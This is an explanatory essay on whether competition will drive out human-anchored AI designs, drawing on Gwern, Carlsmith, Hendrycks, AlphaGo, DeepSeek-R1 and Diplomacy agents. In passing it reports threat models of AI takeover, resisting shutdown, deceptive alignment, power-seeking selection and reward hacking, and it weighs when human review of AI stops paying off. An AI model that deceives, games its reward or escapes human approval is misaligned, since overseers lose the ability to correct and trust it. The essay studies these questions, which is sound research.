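# Competitive pressure against human-like AI designs

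## What human-anchored designs are, and the argument that they will lose

A human-anchored design is an AI system with at least one of three ties to people: it thinks in ways people can follow, it imitates what people do, or it needs a person's approval before it acts. A common argument in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, holds that such designs will not last. According to the argument, each tie makes a system slower, more expensive or less capable, so customers will switch to rivals without it.

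All three ties appear in ordinary software. A tutoring program that does long division line by line, as pupils learn it at school, thinks in a human-like way. A pocket calculator reaches the same answer through operations on binary numbers that no pupil would recognise. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word imitates people, because its makers trained it on what people had typed. Training a system to reproduce what people did in recorded examples is called imitation learning. Google Maps works out a route, but a driver decides whether to follow it. This puts a human in the loop, meaning the system cannot complete an action until a person has approved or chosen it.

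A design can have one tie without the others. A route planner compares roads faster than a driver could follow, but the driver still chooses the route. A self-driving car trained on recordings of human drivers imitates people but acts without anyone's approval. The main alternative to imitation is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error and is rewarded for results, whether or not a person would have acted that way. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned the board game Go without using any human games.

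### Why people want the ties

There are practical reasons to build human-anchored designs. Someone who knows how a colleague would handle a case can guess how a good imitation of that colleague will handle it. An auditor who can read a system's steps can find the one that went wrong. A person who has to approve a payment before it goes out has a chance to stop a mistake.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* gives a more ambitious reason, which concerns future AI with abilities as general as a person's (artificial general intelligence, or AGI). If humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too, and if humans can't, the situation is hopeless anyway. According to the essay, this argument holds only if the AGIs have good social motives, and nobody yet knows what code would produce them.

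In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined the AI company Anthropic, doubts that safety depends on likeness to people. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As he reconstructs their argument, current training methods leave AI systems with a mix of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training. A world that fully satisfied those drives, they argue, would be worth almost nothing to humans, and a superintelligent system would be able to take over and create it.

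Carlsmith thinks the drives may well be strange, but he disputes that strange drives would therefore be catastrophic. The argument assumes a system that pursues some long-term outcome as hard as it can. In such a system, a small flaw in the goal is ruinous even if the flaw is a human one. He argues that developers can choose a less ambitious goal, which is to build a system that follows instructions and rejects certain actions outright, such as resisting shutdown. That refusal doesn't have to rest on human concepts as long as it holds in the dangerous situations the system actually meets.

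In a December 2025 talk, he compared such systems with image classifiers. An attacker can alter a photograph of a gorilla so that the software labels it a school bus, a mistake no person would make, yet the software handles ordinary photographs fairly well, including ones unlike its training data. He also took seriously the possibility that the premise about strangeness is wrong, since language models learn from a vast amount of human writing and may pick up human-like concepts and characters from it.

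Carlsmith concedes that the less human a system's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict what it will do in a new case. Predictability therefore remains a reason to tie AI motives to human ones. He also calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AI with alien drives, and he wants any period of doing so to be short. If his doubt is right and a system can be safe without resembling a person, the world loses less when competition removes the resemblance, but safety-minded buyers also have less reason to pay for it. The case for human approval is unaffected, because it rests on a person's power to say no, whatever the system's motives.

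### The argument in four premises

The short version, that human-anchored designs are worse and therefore doomed, leaves out most of what would have to be true. A fuller version runs like this:

1. The tie costs performance: a system that has it is slower, dearer or less able than the best system without it.
2. Buyers, firms and armies choose between systems by performance, and switch when a rival performs better.
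3. The tie costs them more than it is worth to them.
4. No rule or agreement binds all serious rivals to keep the tie.

It follows that human-anchored designs will drop out of use wherever there is serious competition.

When a design is tied to humans for the sake of safety, its extra cost or lost performance compared with the best unrestricted design is called an alignment tax. If the tax is zero, competition creates no pressure to drop the tie. A large tax does create pressure, but whether anyone gives in to it depends on the argument's other premises.

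Hardly any buyers care only about performance. Firms also pay for warranties, for records they can show a court, and for staying out of the newspapers. If performance were all that mattered to them, the tie would be worth nothing and they would drop it over even the smallest cost. So the sensible reading of premise 2 is that performance drives the choice but isn't the only consideration. Premise 3 is then a comparison between the cost of the tie, c, and its worth to the buyer, v. The buyer drops the tie when c is greater than v.

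The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold. If the tie to humans doesn't hurt performance, nobody gains by cutting it. Sometimes the product is useless without it, as a keyboard would be if it suggested words nobody types. If the people choosing don't go by performance, a better rival may not win. A hospital that buys whatever its present supplier sells may never look at the alternatives. The tie may also be worth keeping despite the loss in performance. A bank that requires a second signature on large transfers loses time on each one but considers the time well spent. Finally, if the law requires every seller to keep the tie, all of them bear the same burden and none can win customers by dropping it, even if buyers would prefer a product without it.

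The words "to them" in premise 3 matter because much of the benefit of a careful design goes to bystanders, who are not party to the sale. If a tie is worth a great deal to everyone affected by a system but little to the firm that pays for it, the firm will drop it. Liability law changes the firm's calculation by making it pay for the damage, so a government can keep a design in use without requiring it.

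### Better at acting, better at learning

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, defends the first premise in detail. The terms "tool" and "agent" go back to Holden Karnofsky, whom Gwern quotes at length. In Karnofsky's account, both kinds of system first calculate which action would score best on some measure, given the data. A tool then shows the user the answer, with reasons and alternatives, whereas an agent carries the action out. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate these two steps in nearly all existing software, so one should expect advanced AI to come as tools, which would be useful and far safer than agents.

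Gwern thinks tools will lose to agents for two reasons. The first is that agents are better at acting. People mostly want results from software, just as a traveller would rather arrive than get excellent directions. A person who has to carry out the software's advice adds delay and, eventually, mistakes. Gwern points to airline accidents, most of which he attributes to errors by crews overseeing autopilots, and to chess played by teams of people and programs, where people did a smaller share of the work as the programs improved. He sees the same pressure in automated trading and military drones.

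Gwern also claims that agents are better at learning. Even a system that only answers questions has to make choices as it learns, such as which examples to study, how long to think about each and what data to ask for next. Gwern cites a theoretical result on a toy problem, which is easy to reconstruct. Somewhere on a line from 0 to 1, the right answer changes from "no" to "yes", and the learner must locate that point to within an error ε. If labelled examples arrive at random, it needs on the order of 1/ε of them. A learner that chooses its own examples can ask about the midpoint, rule out half the line and repeat, which takes only about log₂(1/ε) examples. For an error of one in a thousand, that is roughly 10 examples instead of 1,000.

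Records of expert work also contain few of the situations that follow the worst blunders, because experts avoid making them. A system trained only on these records can go badly wrong in such a situation. An agent that learns by trial and error gets into these situations and learns from them.

The two claims support each other less than Gwern suggests, because his "tool" has two separate restrictions. It cannot act without a person, and it learns only from the data that people give it. Nearly all the evidence about learning concerns the second restriction. A classifier can choose its own training photographs, tune its own settings and decide how long to examine a picture, and still show its answer to a doctor and wait for approval. The argument about learning is therefore an argument against imitation and fixed data. Gwern's case against human approval rests mainly on the argument about acting,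 which concerns delay and error.

Gwern acknowledges that systems that make all these choices are harder to build, can need much more computation to train, and sometimes need more data. But he claims that they eventually perform better, and that the gap probably widens as hardware and datasets grow. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which is on Gwern's own reading list, argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency. Gwern also allows that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though "the pressure will always be there". This amounts to conceding that premises 3 and 4 may fail.

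### The superset proof

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also contains a short argument that Gwern calls a "trivial proof". An agent can always choose to only communicate, in which case it is a tool. The best agent is therefore at least as good as the best tool, and better wherever action helps.

Let T be the set of all behaviours open to the restricted system, A the set open to the unrestricted one, and V(b) the value of behaviour b. Everything in T is also in A, so the maximum of V over A is at least the maximum of V over T. The same reasoning applies to a system restricted to imitating humans, because an unrestricted system can also do what a human would do.

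The proof is mathematically beyond dispute, but it shows rather little. "At least as good" includes "exactly as good", and Gwern notes that a reader could accept the proof and still believe that tools and agents are equally intelligent. The proof also doesn't establish how large any difference is, which a buyer needs to know to weigh it against the value of the tie to humans.

A bigger gap lies between the best behaviour in a set and the behaviour that training finds. The proof compares the best behaviour in each of two sets, but developers compare trained systems, and a search through a larger set can easily end somewhere worse. Gwern makes a version of this caveat when he says that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploring. Elsewhere in the essay he calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex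 from scratch". Restricting a system to human-like behaviour can help guide the search, which is valuable when data or computing time is short.

The proof also compares two machines, but a tool in use is a machine plus a person. The person may have information the machine lacks, such as that the customer has just died or that the bridge on the map closed this morning. An agent could match the pair by asking the person, but then the work would again involve a person.

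Finally, the unrestricted system can ask permission every time, as the restricted system does, and produce the same record of behaviour, but it cannot offer the assurance that it was unable to do otherwise. Some buyers want that assurance, just as some people keep their savings in an account they can't easily draw on. For these buyers, a system's value depends on more than its behaviour, so the function V in the proof omits part of that value.

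### How much a person slows things down

For human approval one can calculate the cost in time. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only a part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before, so the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s is.

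If a ten-hour job consists of nine hours of work that an AI system can do and one hour of review by a person, p is 0.9. If the AI does its part 100 times faster, that part takes 0.09 hours and the review still takes one, so the whole job takes 1.09 hours, which is 9.2 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI would make the job only 10 times faster, because the review would still take an hour.

| Speed of the AI's part | Total time with review | Speed-up of the whole | Share of time spent on review | Further speed-up from dropping review |
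|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10 hours | 1× | 10% | 1.1× |
| 10× | 1.9 hours | 5.3× | 53% | 2.1× |
| 100× | 1.09 hours | 9.2× | 92% | 12× |
| 1,000× | 1.009 hours | 9.9× | 99% | 112× |

The last column shows the competitive advantage a firm would gain by abolishing the review. At the start, the firm would become about a tenth faster, and few managers would take the risk for that. Once the machine is 100 times faster, the same decision makes the firm twelve times as fast as a rival that kept its reviewer, even though the review still takes an hour. Gwern makes the same point with the example of a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. With the overseer in place, that program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. On this reasoning, the first premise can be nearly false of an industry in one year and plainly true of it a few years later.

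The law describes a single chain of steps, which limits what it shows. A firm with many jobs can let the machine start the next one while the reviewer reads the last, and can hire more reviewers. The firm then spends more on wages, but each job waits only for its own review. That delay may be tolerable for a software update, but not for a trade that must happen within a thousandth of a second. Review can also get quicker if the reviewer looks only at a sample or uses software to find the suspicious parts.

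The law also leaves out the benefit of catching mistakes. Suppose that review takes an hour per job and stops one serious mistake in every hundred jobs. Review then saves time overall if such a mistake would take more than a hundred hours to fix, which in many trades it would. If better AI reduces the rate to one in ten thousand, the mistake would have to take more than ten thousand hours to fix. As AI improves, review sacrifices more speed to catch fewer mistakes. Gwern adds that reviewers with little to do lose their skill, until they introduce more errors than they correct. By this calculation, review remains worthwhile only where a single failure would do enormous damage or where the AI still makes frequent errors.

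### Selection among firms and armies

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks makes a more general version of the argument, based on natural selection. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich summarise his reasoning in *The Selfish Machine* before criticising it. Natural selection needs three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three, because there are many different systems, new ones inherit features from old ones, and some spread while others disappear.

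Hendrycks argues that companies and governments under pressure from rivals will adopt whichever systems work best, and that "humans will cede more and more decision-making to them". Those that hold back will fall behind. The systems that spread will be those that replace people, and Hendrycks expects them to become deceptive and power-seeking in time, because natural selection mostly rewards selfishness. He sees this trend in the history of AI, which has moved from programs with rules that people could inspect to neural networks whose abilities surprise their makers.

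Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Dog breeding meets all three conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient breeds because breeders kept aggressive animals from reproducing. People have so far selected AI systems in a similar way, by deciding which ones to copy, release and withdraw. Consumers, regulators and courts set the requirements for a system to succeed, and they can make docility one of them. Boudry and Friederich do accept that if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision, selfish ones would be likely to emerge.

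This is a good answer to the prediction of selfish machines, but a weaker one to the prediction that human-anchored designs will lose. Breeders get what they select for, and a firm may knowingly select the system that never stops to ask its staff. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", and mention breeds raised to fight and armies that would pick the most lethal AI. Their reply does show that the four premises don't rest on anything like a law of nature. Whether the tie survives depends on what buyers want and what lawmakers require (premises 3 and 4).

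Boudry and Friederich's historical evidence is aviation and nuclear power, two dangerous technologies that grew safer while companies and states competed over them. Airlines found that passengers cared about safety more than almost anything, and the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. It helped that passengers were choosing risks for themselves, whereas users of AI will often be choosing them for other people. Boudry and Friederich name two more differences. Engineers understand how a reactor fails and can write rules to prevent the loss of coolant, whereas AI has so many uses that regulators may not identify its dangers in advance. The inner workings of AI systems also remain largely opaque to the people who build them.

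Nuclear power also shows how a safety rule can put companies at a disadvantage when it doesn't apply to all their competitors. Boudry and Friederich cite analysts who believe that the safety standards for reactors became excessive and held back the industry's growth. Every reactor operator had to meet the standards, so none could undercut another by ignoring them. But the owners of gas and coal plants sold the same electricity without having to meet them.

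## Go and after: imitating people against learning by trial and error

Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory, provides an unusually clear test of how much imitating people limits a program. Between 2015 and 2017 the AI company DeepMind built a series of Go programs that depended less and less on records of human play. DeepMind published comparisons between them, which show roughly how much of the improvement came from dropping the human examples.

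### AlphaGo started from human games

A Go player has about 250 legal moves to choose from, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. A strong program has to guess which moves deserve attention and how good the resulting positions are. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained neural networks to make both guesses. They worked in three stages:

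1. One network learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions in games on an online Go server. On positions it had not met before, it picked the human player's move 57% of the time. The best earlier system managed 44.4%.
2. A copy of this network then improved through self-play, which is reinforcement learning against copies of oneself. After each game, the training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The copy went on to beat the original in more than 80% of their games.
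3. Another network learned to forecast the winner from 30 million positions, each taken from a different game of self-play. When the team tried complete human games for this stage, the network memorised the results and judged new positions badly.

During a match, AlphaGo combined these networks with a tree search, a procedure that tries out many sequences of moves and records how they turn out. The search used the imitation network to choose which moves to try first. It scored the positions it reached using the forecasting network and quick simulated games.

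The self-play network from stage 2 was the stronger player, but AlphaGo played worse when that network suggested the moves. Silver and colleagues suppose that people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on one move and so leaves the search fewer to explore. The best version of AlphaGo still relied on imitation for part of its strength. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. A later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

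### AlphaGo Zero did without them

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, presented DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The program started with the rules of Go but no human games to learn from, and at first it played at random.

For every position, its network produces a probability p(a) for each possible move a, and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search looks ahead from the position and arrives at its own probabilities, π(a). When the game ends, it has an actual result, z. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

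(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

(The full formula adds a small penalty that discourages memorising.) The first term is large when the forecast was wrong. The second is large when the network gave little probability to moves the search rated highly. Because the search looks ahead, its ratings are usually better than the network's initial ones. Training the network towards them strengthens the next search, which produces better ratings to train on.

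The same formula trains a network to imitate people if the target is the move a human player made instead of the search's move probabilities. DeepMind trained an identical network this way to compare the two methods.

The first AlphaGo Zero trained for about three days by playing 4.9 million games against itself. It then beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions of the match against Lee Sedol. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attributed its power to a method "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

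The score exaggerates how much AlphaGo Zero gained from doing without human data, because it also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. A fairer comparison is with an imitator that had the same network. The imitator predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, 54.3% of the time against 49.0%, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to train. Imitation training rewards a network for reproducing a player's mistakes, while self-play rewards it only for winning. The imitator had also learned from amateur games, so one trained on professional games might have done better against AlphaGo Zero.

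DeepMind's AlphaGo Master started from human games and then improved through the same kind of self-play. It had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days and 29 million games of self-play, beat Master 89 games to 11. Master also used some hand-designed features, so the gap doesn't show the effect of the human games alone. Still, the result suggests that starting from imitation did far less harm than relying only on imitation.

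In Go, a system that only imitates people plays worse than one that learns from results, so the first premise of the competition argument is true there. The other premises hardly applied, because DeepMind's researchers chose between programs by their strength, with no regulator and no customers who might have wanted human-like play. Go is also a competitive game, and self-play can fail in games where the program must cooperate with human partners.

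### R1-Zero: language models without human worked examples

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn by imitation. In a stage called pretraining, developers train a network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, most of it written by people. To make a model better at hard problems, developers often trained it further on worked solutions written by people. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek left this step out because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning limited what a model could discover.

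Researchers gave a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, problems whose answers a program could check. The model had to write out its reasoning and then an answer. They rewarded it for correct answers in the required format, regardless of the reasoning.

The algorithm generates a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If r is the answer's reward, m the average and s the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the answer's advantage is (r − m)/s. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of 16 answers are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and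 the model learns nothing from the question.

The method therefore needs a model that already gets some answers right. DeepSeek's model initially scored 15.6% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. By the end of training it scored 77.9%, or 86.7% when the researchers sampled several answers and took the most common one. During training, its responses grew longer and it went back to check its own steps more often.

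Despite its name, the finished model, R1-Zero, only loosely resembles AlphaGo Zero. It started from a vast amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random moves. In that respect, R1-Zero is closer to AlphaGo Master.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It was also poor at ordinary requests. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, by first training on a few thousand examples of conversational, human-like reasoning and then alternating between reinforcement learning and further examples. Guo and colleagues published scores for each stage, some of which appear here:

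| Test | R1-Zero | After the human-like examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |

The human-like examples lowered the model's score by 19 points on AIME and 30 on CNMO, a Chinese mathematics competition. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop in reasoning to the small number of examples. Later training recovered all of the loss on AIME but only part of it on CNMO and GPQA. The stages differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of human-like reasoning, but it does show that in exchange DeepSeek got a model, R1, that was far better at the everyday requests most customers make.

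DeepSeek did measure how one part of the repair affected performance. During R1's reinforcement learning, it added a reward for keeping the reasoning in a single language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a test in which the team trained a much smaller model with and without this reward. The model's language became steadily more mixed without it. The reward kept the language consistent, left the mathematics score about the same and slightly lowered the programming score. DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer output they can read.

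In terms of the third premise, the tie had a small cost, c, and a larger value to the firm, v. This is limited evidence, though, because it comes from a single small model, and requiring one language is a much weaker demand than requiring reasoning that people can follow.

### Does human data set a ceiling?

Silver and Sutton (2025) generalize from results like these in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver is the first author of both Go papers, and Richard Sutton co-wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They argue that imitation alone can reproduce many human abilities competently but probably can't go beyond them in most important fields, since nobody can learn an undiscovered theorem from existing records. They also think the best human data is running out.

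Silver and Sutton also criticize training on human ratings, in which a person judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. A system trained this way cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate, and they call this limit "an impenetrable ceiling". They would rather base rewards on consequences, such as a student's exam results or the measured strength of a new material. They imagine a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits living in things. People got past such ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton think AI will have to do the same.

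Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It too began with human work, about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians. It then generated about 100 million more, using software to verify each step, so most of its training material was its own.

Imitation is probably less limiting than this suggests. Someone who learned from a thousand doctors could know things that no single doctor knows, and could avoid mistakes that only a few of them make. AlphaGo also reached professional strength by searching among moves it had learned to suggest by imitating people, though it needed self-play to learn to judge positions.

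A bigger difficulty is replacing human judgement. Silver and Sutton admit that earlier reinforcement learning did not get beyond simulated problems with precisely defined rewards, and that researchers moved to human data because it covered so many more tasks. Software can tell who won a game of Go or check a formal proof, but it may take decades to find out whether a pension plan was good advice. A developer can reward something quicker to measure, but then the system may learn to raise the measurement without doing the job, which AI researchers call reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a training run in which the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. Guo and colleagues say their method needs a reliable way of checking answers.

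So imitation is at the greatest disadvantage in work where attempts take few resources and software can check the results quickly. In other work, a firm that drops human examples and ratings may have no good replacement for them.

### Where a language model's ability comes from

The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a different case for the continued importance of human data, in reply to Gwern's essay on tools and agents. He accepts that companies will build useful agents, but argues that their intelligence comes mainly from pretraining on human text. He describes GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, as an "intelligence forklift" with a light adapter attached. The forklift is the pretrained text predictor, which by his figure took 99.9% of the computing, and the adapter is the later training that turns it into a chatbot.

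Barak's reason is that training on fixed data is fast. A developer can feed a model huge amounts of existing text at once, and every word provides a correction. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce a whole attempt before it gets a result, and the result for an attempt thousands of words long may be only "right" or "wrong". Barak doubts that anyone could give a model trillions of training steps this way.

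By the time of R1-Zero, the balance had already shifted a little toward trial and error. By a rough calculation, its reinforcement learning took about 4% as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, a medical evaluation, says that DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and uses 37 billion of its parameters for each one. At six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, a common rule of thumb, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip managed 350 trillion operations a second, that is some 2.6 million chip-hours. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 101,000 for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning.

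Developers have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning. By 2026 some people speculated, without measurements, that its cost might be catching up with that of pretraining. If they were even roughly right, Barak's 99.9% no longer describes the leading models.

Even if the percentage is right, his argument has a weakness, because a stage that uses little computing can still decide which of two products is better. Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's AIME score by 62 points for that extra 4%. If competitors all start with similar models trained by imitation, customers will choose between them based on what reinforcement learning adds. On the other hand, the same training applied to a network that had never seen human text would have had no correct answers to reward. Competition therefore pushes developers to add trial and error to imitation, but gives them much less reason to abandon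 imitation, at least while human text remains the cheapest way to reach a useful starting point.

### Building AI only by imitation

Some safety researchers would like developers to stop after the first stage. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Michael Cohen asked whether AI systems that imitate people but run much faster could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AGI.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced AI trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. They reason that no person has ever seized control of the world and killed everyone in it, so a system that did so would be a very bad imitation of a person, and an advanced imitator should be a good one. They also respond to six objections, all of which they think are mistaken. One is the deceptive alignment argument, that training could produce a system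 with aims of its own that imitates people only as long as this serves those aims. Cohen and Hutter do not claim that AI in general is probably safe.

Cohen formalizes this idea in his work on online imitation learning, where the imitator can still consult the person after it has started acting. The imitator keeps several plausible models of the person. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the person what to do the rest of the time. If one model gives 70% to action A and 30% to action B, and another gives 60% and 40%, the imitator does A 60% of the time, does B 30% of the time, and asks the remaining 10% of the time. If one of the models is accurate, the imitator acting alone is never more likely to take an action than the person would be. This limits how likely a disaster can become if it would have been very unlikely with the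 person in charge. As the imitator rules out bad models, it needs to ask less often.

The guarantee is only as good as the person being copied, because a faithful copy of a careless engineer or a fraudster will also be careless or commit fraud.

The usual objection is that pure imitators could not compete. A scientist can work on an unfamiliar problem for ten years and finish with new knowledge. A system whose training ended with the recorded examples can take notes, but it doesn't keep learning in this way. If it did keep learning from its own results, it would no longer be a pure imitator, and the safety argument would not cover what it became. DeepSeek's R1-Zero gives some idea of how much performance would be lost. Without reinforcement learning, the model would have stayed at 15.6% on AIME, although training on human solutions would have made up part of the difference.

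Cohen's answer relies on speed and numbers. A thousand imitators working at ten times human speed would do 10,000 years of human work in a year. This would be a huge advantage in tasks limited by the amount of competent work available, such as testing software or reading scientific papers. It would help less where work has to wait for experiments, and it might not help at all if the problem needs an idea that none of the people imitated could have had.

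Speed and numbers also somewhat weaken the safety argument. No person has ever taken over the world, but the recorded examples don't include anyone with a thousand copies working at ten times normal speed. They are therefore weaker evidence about how people, or good imitations of them, would behave with that much power.

Even if fast imitators could keep up with other AI systems, the plan would still depend on the fourth premise being false. Cohen says someone would have to convince every serious AGI laboratory to stick to imitation, a task he calls neither trivial nor hopeless. The low price of adding reinforcement learning makes that task harder. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero at $202,000 of rented computing time. An agreement to stop at imitation would have to bind everyone who could get a good pretrained model and raise a similar sum.

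## Diplomacy and Overcooked: games in which human-like play wins

A Go program only has to beat its opponent. AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, could play moves that no professional would have chosen, because nobody else had to understand them. In games where players need each other's help, programs trained the same way do much worse with people, and knowing how people play is an advantage.

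### Why self-play works against opponents

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player has a minimax strategy, which does as well as possible against the most damaging reply. If the game is balanced, a player who follows this strategy won't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. With enough computing, suitable forms of self-play approach such a strategy without any information about people. If a human opponent makes a mistake, the program's result is better than expected.

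A partner's mistake, unlike an opponent's, hurts both players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the agent takes the branch where a perfect opponent would hold it to 3 points. The human opponent makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent takes the branch that leads to 8 points if its partner chooses well. The human partner makes a mistake, and they get 1 point, the worst possible result.

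An agent trained through self-play can fail to coordinate even with a partner who makes no mistakes. Two people who meet in a corridor can pass each other if both step to their left or both step to their right. Agents trained through self-play settle on one such convention more or less by chance and never have to learn the others. Carroll and colleagues mention agents trained together at Hanabi, a cooperative card game, that came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would immediately understand. More computing doesn't help, because the agents have already solved the problem of playing with each other.

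### Diplomacy learned from scratch

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for a majority of its 34 supply centres. Each turn they negotiate in private and then reveal all their orders at once, including any orders to support another player's units.

Researchers often use a version without negotiation, called no-press Diplomacy. Players still need allies but have to guess what they will do. An order to support an attack has no effect unless it matches the attack exactly, so shared habits matter a great deal.

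*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained through self-play without human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA averaged 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, the researchers tested one agent against six copies of another. Equally good players would average a seventh of the points, or 14.3%.

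| One agent | Six copies of | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot (learned from human games) | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | a second, separately trained DORA | 3–8% |
| Hybrid | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Hybrid | DORA | 3.2% |

A single DORA scored below average among SearchBots, and a single SearchBot scored almost nothing among DORAs. DORAs from two separate training runs also did badly when one played among copies of the other, so the difficulty isn't unique to people. Each run produces its own way of playing, and a lone player who doesn't know it does badly.

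The hybrid learned to judge positions through self-play, but during training it considered only moves suggested by a network trained on human games. It did far better than DORA against the SearchBots, though it too failed against six DORAs.

### A penalty for unusual moves

Starting from human games isn't enough, because further self-play gradually carries an agent away from human habits. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore kept a penalty in place throughout training. Each player in their model tries to maximise

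u(π) − λ · D(π‖τ)

Here π is the player's policy, the probability of each move, and u(π) is the player's expected reward given what the others do. The policy τ comes from a network trained to imitate human players and stays fixed. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)), which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows when the player often makes moves that people rarely make.

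The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, with zero meaning no penalty. The player stays close to what people would do when λ is large, even if another move has a higher expected reward, and mostly pursues reward when λ is small.

For a single decision where each move a has a known value Q(a), the best policy under this objective makes π(a) proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ). Suppose people play move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B is worth 0.1 more. The player then chooses B about 11% of the time when λ is 1, 23% when λ is 0.1, and almost always when λ is 0.01. A better move can therefore replace the usual one, but the less often people make it, the larger its advantage has to be.

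### Diplodocus and Cicero against people

The 2022 team's agent, Diplodocus, used different values of λ for predicting other players and for choosing its own moves. When predicting, it assumed a mixture of player types, some close to human habits and others more focused on reward. For its own moves, it used a very small λ (0.0001, except on the first turn), so it followed human habits less closely than it expected other players to.

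Four agents played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six humans, who knew that one player was a machine but not which. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA came 32nd with 13%. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans, but its lead over DORA is large.

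BRBot, the agent in sixth place, had no penalty on its own moves. It trained by maximising its reward against agents that imitated people, and it averaged 23%. The tournament results don't clearly separate it from Diplodocus. Unlike DORA, both had practised with players who behaved roughly like people.

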